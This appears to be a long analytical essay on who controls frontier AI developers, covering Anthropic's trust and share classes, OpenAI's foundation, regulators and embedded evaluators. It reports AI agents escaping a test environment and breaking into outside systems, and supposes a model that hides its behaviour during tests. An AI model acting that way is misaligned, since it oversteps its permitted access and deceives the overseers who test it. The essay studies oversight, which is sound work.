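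The size of the stake also affects the government's incentives. Two percent of a $3 trillion company is $60 billion, which would give Washington a financial reason to help the company grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out. The government would then own part of a company it regulates. Fortune (2026) calls a stake in companies that lose so much money "a bailout in a blazer". That description fits a purchase better than a gift, because a government that receives free shares puts in no cash, though it might feel obliged to put some in later.

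Sanders's bill addresses part of this by forbidding the use of the fund to rescue a failing AI company, though Congress could still rescue one with other money. A levy also leaves the government less obligated to the companies than a gift does, because they have no choice about paying it. The same could be true of the 5 percent idea if Congress set the percentage for every developer by law and no company could offer its shares in a private conversation with the president.

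### People in other countries

An American fund would pay Americans. A translator in Nairobi would get nothing from it, though she may lose her work to the same AI model and her writing may have helped train it. Her government could buy shares or tax AI services used in Kenya, but it has far less money than Singapore, and a small country that taxes a foreign developer risks losing access to its products.

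The Windfall Clause was partly an answer to this problem, because a company can promise to give money anywhere, while a parliament mostly spends on its own voters. O'Keefe and colleagues work through a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect the world to produce $268 trillion. It would owe 1 percent of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and 20 percent of the rest:

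$$0.01 \times (2{,}680 - 268) + 0.20 \times (5{,}000 - 2{,}680) = 488.12 \text{ billion dollars.}$$

That is almost a tenth of its profit. Shared among the roughly 10 billion people who may be alive by then, it comes to about $49 each, in 2010 dollars. The money would do more good if it went mainly to the poorest.

They also argue that signing early is cheap. They estimate that the promise costs a company $649 million today if it has a 1 percent chance of ever making such profits and those profits are 40 years away. Discounting the same payments at 10 percent a year from 2060 gives a figure closer to $1 billion, but a large company could afford either. But the promise gets more expensive as success becomes more likely. A developer now worth over a trillion dollars would give up far more by signing than it would have in 2019, and its new public shareholders might object.

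The clause would pay nothing for now. The world produces well over $100 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $100 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still making operating losses in the third quarter. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a company might use accounting tricks to avoid paying, or break its promise. Their formula also misses any company that does a lot of damage to workers abroad without ever earning a windfall.

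### Money without votes

A passive stake gives the public a share of the gains but no new way to prevent harm. If the US government owned 5 percent of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares, it would cast about 2.5 percent of the general vote. A similar stake in OpenAI would not let it appoint any directors. Its power to block a dangerous release would still come from law.

Some people want public funds to hold shares without votes. The coalition whose letter Cato quotes fears that politicians would use government shareholdings to push "partisan, moral, or philosophical agendas" on companies. A president who could fire a developer's chief executive might also care more about loyalty than safety. A fund without votes avoids these problems and can still pay a dividend.

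Sanders wants the public to have votes because he thinks money is not enough. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no". Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a candidate's platform, supports his bill and would also have the public appoint or elect a majority of directors at every frontier AI company. That would separate control from ownership, since a government could require public directors without owning any shares.

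Even half the votes would not give Sanders's commissioners the authority to stop a training run. They would have to act through their directors, who might only equal the private owners' directors in number. The bill also forbids the commissioners to vote in any way that coordinates the behavior of competing AI companies. This is a sensible rule against price-fixing by a common owner, but it might also prevent the commissioners from voting for every developer to delay a dangerous kind of model. If each developer would agree to the delay only if its competitors did too, the commissioners would have to ask Congress or a regulator to impose it.

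## Trusts and foundations that hold control without profit

Sanders's bill would bar the people who run his fund from owning shares in AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already apply a similar idea to their own governance. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation chooses all of OpenAI's. The people who run the trust and the foundation are supposed to make decisions without considering their own gain.

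Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg. If releasing a model a month early added one dollar to the share price, each founder would be $240 million richer on paper, while a trustee would gain nothing. The founders might still be right about the release, and they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. But it is hard to judge calmly whether a model is safe enough when that much money depends on the answer.

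Anthropic gave a more general argument when it announced the trust in 2023. Shareholders elect directors, can sue them and often pay them in shares, so directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first. Customers and suppliers can bargain with the company, but a stranger who might die in an attack planned with its model has no way to do so. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may weigh that stranger's interests, but nobody can require it to do so on the stranger's behalf. The trust is meant to fill that gap. Anthropic called it an experiment and said it was not yet ready to present it as an example for others.

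### One share and five trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It owns one share, the only one in Class T, which carries no vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Unless the trust agreement has other rules, only a trustee's colleagues can decline to renew her, which makes the one-year term a less strict check than it sounds. The agreement was still secret in early October 2026, when loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, urged the company to publish it.

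Turnover has been high. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in late October. Lichtenberg lists three others: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who had joined in January, was no longer on the list.

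The Class T share lets the trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust began with fewer seats and gained the rest over time. By early October it had filled three of the four: Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official (loops worked out by elimination that Liddell's seat was one of the trust's). The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps left in May.

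Anthropic must also warn the trustees before certain major actions. Under the charter that applied before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. For share transfers, an older version of the charter gave the trustees five calendar days to intervene, according to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The trustees could contact the directors in that time, but probably could not find a new one.

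According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the listing documents give the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to work through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Four directors could dismiss him, because the board chooses the chief executive. The trust also has no stop authority of its own.

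### The founders' share and the employees' shares

Of the five classes of common stock in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), three exist only to give someone a vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
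| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Dario Amodei owns about 2 percent of Anthropic, according to a person quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and still control the general vote.

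The seven founders each have one vote on how to cast the Class F share, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, although some decisions need more. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as Class A shareholders' votes. The arrangement could easily last for decades. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, once fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it.

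After that, the trust would keep its four seats and Class A shareholders would elect the other directors. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders couldn't replace all of their directors at once, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms are an old defence against takeovers, and many large companies have dropped them because they make boards slower to respond to shareholders.

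Because the trust chooses most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which need not have a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on that committee, which also oversees governance. The trust's control therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee, even though the trust should act as a check on the founders.

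Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg puts the fund's stake at about 5 percent of the company, presumably counting shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The fund's shares carry no general vote, so Anthropic has separated the money for public purposes from the power to choose directors.

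### Overruling the trustees

In 2023 Anthropic said it had included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It thought this necessary because few people get an experiment like this right the first time. The size of the required majority matters because the trustees are little more than advisers if the founders can easily overrule them.

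Press accounts usually give the figure as 85 percent of the voting power. It comes from an old charter, which AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes. The relevant clause required either 85 percent of the general votes, excluding the trust's own, or separate majorities of particular groups, including 75 percent of the votes of most of the preferred shares (the kind that venture investors hold). AI Lab Watch wasn't convinced that this clause was the failsafe. In the charter of September 2026, loops found that turning the trust's share into an ordinary one also required the trust's consent, and guessed that the real override must be in the trust agreement.

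The 85 percent figure is a poor guide to the listed company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would presumably do so through their Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified protections.

Who has to agree makes a big difference. If the founders needed 85 percent of the general vote, they would start with 50.1 percent and need another 34.9 points from the remaining 49.9, or about 70 percent of the Class A vote, including their own shares. Pension funds and other outside investors could then block them. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need their own staff to agree instead.

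Employees might be a better check than outside investors, because they know the models and many joined Anthropic for its stated mission. But they are also paid partly in shares, and a founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. People with some of the largest stakes in the company can overrule the trustees, who have none.

### A release that the trustees want to delay

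Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model and the founders want to release it on Monday. The trustees have heard that the model sometimes hides what it is doing during tests, and they want three more months of testing.

The trustees' right to notice covers transfers of a capable model, but letting customers use one on Anthropic's own service may not count as a transfer. The trustees would probably depend on a director or a worried employee to learn of it.

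The trustees first ask the board to delay the release. If all four Class T directors agree, they outvote the other three and tell Amodei to wait. If he refuses, they can replace him. With a full and sympathetic board, the trustees could get their delay before the weekend is over.

But in early October one of the trust's four seats was empty. The directors would then split three to three, and under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive breaks a tie as long as he has no conflict of interest in the vote. If the listed company has kept that rule, Amodei would break the tie in favour of release. The trustees could fill the seat, but they would have to find a willing director by Monday. If the trust leaves a seat empty for months, it therefore lacks a majority when it is most likely to need one.

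The Class T directors may also think the model is safe. The trustees can replace them, but the new directors must use their own judgement too, because directors owe their duties to the company and don't take orders from whoever elected them. By the time the new directors meet, the company may already have released the model. The board could then withdraw it, but couldn't undo what people had already done with it.

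Despite their 50.1 percent, the founders have limited formal ways to oppose the trustees. Their Class F share lets them fill the other three seats but not remove a Class T director. They would need the employees' support to overrule the trustees, and a vote would take time and attract publicity. They could get faster results by threatening to resign and take the staff with them. OpenAI's board faced a similar threat in 2023.

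### Altman's five days out of office

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could raise money and pay investors a limited profit. The nonprofit's board controlled both. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on that board.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned the same day. None of the four held shares in the company on behalf of investors, and investors could not vote them out, so on paper control without profit had worked as designed.

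Altman's dismissal lasted until the following Tuesday night. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, then to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the directors who had removed him, including Sutskever, lost their seats.

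OpenAI's directors lost because they controlled a legal entity whose value lay in employees who could leave and computers that belonged to Microsoft. No court or shareholder overruled them. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The deal was unlikely to survive if the company collapsed.

The crisis only partly tested how such a board would handle a dangerous model. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the events, concluded that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's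 safety processes and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

The directors also explained very little at the time to employees, who had to choose between them and a popular chief executive. If the board had described a specific danger in a specific model, some employees might have taken its side. Anthropic's trustees would also need to persuade employees in a dispute, and they would be in a better position to do so if they had evidence ready before it began.

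### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the corporation's board. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities in their states and could have sued to stop the plan. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made several commitments to them.

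On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. That goes further than ordinary public benefit law, which requires directors to balance the two. The Foundation's safety and security committee can demand safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own standards. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI also promised Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

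In the dispute over Monday's release, Kolter's committee could block it directly, while Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade, outvote or replace directors to do the same. OpenAI's arrangement also gives public officials a written promise to enforce, though they would first have to find out that the company had broken it.

OpenAI's weakness is that the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. The two boards were almost identical when the restructuring took effect, and Altman was on both. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Two is still few, and a director who approves a release on the company's board is unlikely to overrule that decision at the Foundation.

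The Foundation isn't free of financial interest either. Based on their value at the end of 2025, a 10 percent fall in its OpenAI shares would cost it $14 billion. It also has rights to more shares, which it will get only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, so it has a reason to favor growth. It has promised $25 billion for work on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Even directors who want no money for themselves may fear a delay, because a lower share price means less money for medical research. Anthropic avoided this conflict by giving its trust no claim on profits.

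### Do the trustees know enough about AI?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The prospectus describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four serving in late October came from global health, national security, economics and physics, and none had made a career in AI safety. The first group included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and was one of the field's best-known researchers, but he has left.

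The same gap appears in the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. As a drug company's chief executive, Narasimhan has relevant experience of testing products that can kill people. But judging whether a model behaved well in a test because it is safe or because it recognised the test takes different knowledge.

Anthropic has said it chose these trustees because of the broad range of decisions ahead. When it announced Fontaine's appointment, Dario Amodei said it would help the trust guide the company through choices that affect the global balance of power. Daniela Amodei gave a similar reason for Bernanke's, citing AI's effect on jobs. Trustees also arguably don't need to evaluate models themselves, because their job is to choose directors and to notice if those directors stop listening to the people who evaluate them.

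That reply is fair but incomplete. Hospital trustees are rarely surgeons, but they can look at death rates, and Anthropic's trustees have no such simple number. If the company's researchers tell them a model is fine, they need someone independent to ask. They could hire advisers or meet an embedded evaluator without managers present. Either would probably help more than adding one specialist to a group of five.

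### Ben & Jerry's in Israel

So far the worry has been that trustees will do too little. Fried and Reiter's "AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk" describes the opposite danger, that people who control a company without owning it will use it for causes its owners never agreed to fund.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever said that sales in Israel would continue under a new arrangement, and the board objected. Several American states then sold Unilever shares under their laws against boycotts of Israel. New York's state pension fund alone said it would sell $111 million worth. Unilever eventually sold the Israeli business to its local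 licensee, and the board sued Unilever.

The people who chose the boycott bore almost none of its cost, and the same could happen at an AI company. If a three-month delay cost Anthropic 5 percent of its sales, that would be about $1 billion at October's rate. The trustees would pay none of it, so they may ask for too much delay. A chatbot company also has many more political decisions to make than an ice cream company, such as how its chatbot answers questions about abortion or Gaza.

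Anthropic's trust is less exposed to this than Ben & Jerry's was. Its trustees can't make product decisions, and they need the support of at least four directors. The company also warned buyers of the shares in its filing that it may make decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so a shareholder who dislikes the arrangement could have bought something else. But the stated purpose, "the long-term benefit of humanity", is vague enough to justify almost anything. A badly judged delay could also harm people who never bought a share, such as patients waiting for a drug that the model would have helped to find.

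### A century of Danish foundations

If control without personal profit made companies reckless or lazy with other people's money, we would expect to see it in northern Europe, where industrial foundations control many large companies. An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns or controls an ordinary business, usually because a founder gave it the shares. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer for over a century. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28 percent of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk and 77 percent of the votes. Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen report that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and close to half the value of its main stock index.

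These companies seem to do about as well as others. Thomsen and Caspar Rose's "Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance" (2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than companies with ordinary investors. "Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners" (2018), by Thomsen and three colleagues, found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite this research's finding that about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, against 10 percent of others.

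That gap probably overstates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders tend to leave a foundation a company that has already succeeded, and a company that has lasted one generation is more likely to last another. Replacing managers less often can reflect patience or inattention, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Still, the Danish record is decent evidence against the idea that a company will fail if nobody at the top is getting rich from it.

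Danish foundations provide much less evidence about safety. A brewer's foundation almost never has to decide whether to hold back a profitable product because it might harm strangers. Most Danish foundations are also entitled to a large share of their company's profits, so they lose money when the company does badly. In that respect they resemble the OpenAI Foundation and not Anthropic's trust, which has control but no financial claim. That arrangement has hardly been tried in a company of Anthropic's size.

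In "The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms" (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies performed better when they had more "managerial distance" from the foundations that owned them, which is greater when different people run the foundation and the company. This may be because a foundation board that isn't involved in running the business can judge its managers more objectively. Anthropic's trust scores well on this measure because its trustees do not sit on the company's board, while OpenAI does not because its foundation and company boards overlap.

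A foundation can also act quickly when it wants to. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's foundation demanded sweeping changes to the company's board, after the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly and its shares had fallen by more than half from their peak. The directors proposed smaller changes. The chairman and six other independent directors then stepped down, and the foundation's chairman became chairman of the company's board as well. The foundation got its way within weeks, but the dispute was about sales, and it left the two boards less separate than before.

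The Danish Business Authority, a state agency, supervises Denmark's industrial foundations and can remove board members who are no longer fit to serve.

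## Regulators and independent supervisors with no shares

The Danish Business Authority gets its power from statute, not from owning shares. The equivalent for frontier AI would be a body with legal powers over developers and nothing to gain from their share prices.

A pension fund that owns the whole market can still profit from the early release of an AI model when most of the damage falls on households and governments. A regulator with no shares has no financial reason to ignore that damage. It should also count benefits that don't earn the developer money.

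Those households never agreed to take the risk, and only a law can protect them before the damage happens. A law can also make a company hand over documents that shareholders rarely see, and it binds a founder with 50.1 percent of the votes as firmly as anyone else. A government that also owns shares in the developer loses part of this advantage.

### Who can stop what

The table compares the main regimes in December 2026. The two California rows describe bills as introduced in 2025, not powers in use.

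| Regime | What it can see | What it can order | What it can stop | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | Documents on request; models, through its own tests | Corrections; fines of up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Sale of a model in the EU | EU budget |
| Illinois SB 315 | Results of outside audits, from 2028 | The audits | Nothing, through an audit alone | Developers, if they hire auditors the way companies hire accountants |
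| California SB 813 | Developers' safety measures, through licensed private bodies | Conditions for keeping a certificate | Nothing directly | Probably developers, through fees |
| California AB 1405 | Who the AI auditors are, and complaints about them | Rules on auditors' independence | Nothing at a developer | Probably the companies under audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports, from January 2027 | Fines, through the courts | Nothing | New York State |
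| US and UK testing institutes | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing | Nothing | Taxpayers |
| White House accord | Whatever outside auditors report | Nothing enforceable | Nothing | Left open |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | For METR, most internal systems | Nothing | Nothing | Donors for METR; Anthropic for Accenture |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Selected models, records and staff | Nothing | Nothing directly | Transluce and METR take no fee |

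Only the Commission can legally take a model off the market, and it can do so only in Europe. None of these bodies has a clear power to halt a training run.

### Questions from Brussels

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

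The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test a model itself.

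In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

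Officially, the European Commission has only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. It plans to open formal proceedings this month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

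The AI Act may not fully cover the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Act exempts some research done before a product goes on sale, and that lawyers disagree about how far the exemption reaches here. KultureGeek notes that makers of the riskiest models must still assess and reduce the risks of developing them and report serious incidents. A broad exemption would leave a big gap, because the attack happened during testing inside OpenAI.

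The maximum fine, 3 percent of annual sales, is also small for companies this size. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year in October, so its maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion, or 0.2 percent of the company's value at its offering price. Losing its European customers would cost Anthropic much more.

### American laws and a White House promise

Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced today's models several times. Under SB 813, California's attorney general would license private bodies to certify developers, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with California and follow rules on independence. Independence will matter in Illinois too, since a developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

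New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed that ban.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test models, often before release. They have technical staff that most regulators lack, but they depend on developers' cooperation.

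American authorities can also act after an incident. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into the whole industry. Lawsuits are slow, but they can force a company to produce internal documents.

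In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to use independent outside auditors or evaluators. President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report copied by Formosa Deportiva. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its own assessors in November.

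### METR's six people at Anthropic

Dario Amodei promised in September to put outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. One reason to do this is that evaluators used to test mainly the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development.

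On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

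A METR co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) said the group's most informative work on Anthropic so far came from a separate project. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

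METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) two weeks before Anthropic's listing, when the company had plenty of reason to want good news. The episode is decent evidence that an outsider without shares or formal powers can contradict a developer in public. But according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting commercial secrets and avoiding showing competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot check how much of the redacted material they cover.

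METR is funded by donations and takes no fee, though it accepts free access to the models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is too big to depend on this fee, but it has an interest in protecting the partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

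### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. They have much less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. They cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

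Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the Apollo team can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

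Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its six weeks of access were due to start in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The last restriction is serious because internal models were involved in the summer's incidents.

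Assessors also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. It said they had broken rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

Transluce's arrangement looks better than METR's at Anthropic in one respect. Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, which has the power to halt a release. METR's team at Anthropic has no similar committee to go to, so it would have to persuade managers, directors or the public.

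### What bank supervisors have that evaluators lack

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors regulators station permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff. Bank examiners also have more power than Anthropic's evaluators.

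Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, identify features that make bank supervision work and that Anthropic's plan lacks. The state or a compulsory levy on all banks funds the supervisor, so a bank that dislikes an examiner's letter cannot cut the examiner's budget. The supervisor also has a set of escalating measures that everyone knows in advance. It starts with a question, then issues a warning, then an order. If these fail, it can freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw the bank's licence. It rarely needs these strongest measures, because a bank that expects an order will usually act on the warning.

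Rosenbacke and colleagues want anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A good answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. Most developers would have to answer the second question by saying that outsiders can warn and publish but cannot stop anything.

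The proposed supervisor is a team inside each developer, paid from a pool that all the developers would fund and an independent body would run. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One member of the team, who would not report to the chief executive, would have the authority to stop any action on a short published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

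In the dispute over Monday's release, this supervisor could hold the model back without needing a board majority. The company would have a right to a fast appeal, and an emergency stop would expire soon unless the independent body extended it.

To answer the third question, each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also say in advance which checks must be complete before the next step. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

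Developers could set this up by contract before any law existed. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined members and expelled those that failed. But a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract, and one that signed alone would fall behind its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the stops to begin only once enough developers have signed, with a law to follow.

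*Who Can Say No?* argues for its design but doesn't test it. It collects fifty older mechanisms, from juries to product recalls, but a list of examples can't show how often such arrangements fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the theories they draw on don't establish that their measures would work. Three of the four writers also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

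Belfield would give similar powers to the state in stages. When he wrote in 2024, developers already had to notify the US government of very large training runs. Next they would submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually each run might need approval, as rocket launches do. After independent tests, regulators could also decide whether to authorise a release.

### Credit Suisse and the 737 MAX

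FINMA, Switzerland's financial regulator, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them. By its own count, it carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points on which the bank had to act. But FINMA never used its strongest powers. In March 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend, and its competitor UBS took it over.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor must use the powers it has. FINMA's strongest power, closing the bank, may have been too drastic to be a believable threat, since closing one that size could have started the panic FINMA feared. FINMA could not fine the bank either, and later asked for that power. An AI regulator whose only serious power was to shut down OpenAI would probably hesitate to use it, but it might use a power to delay one release by four weeks.

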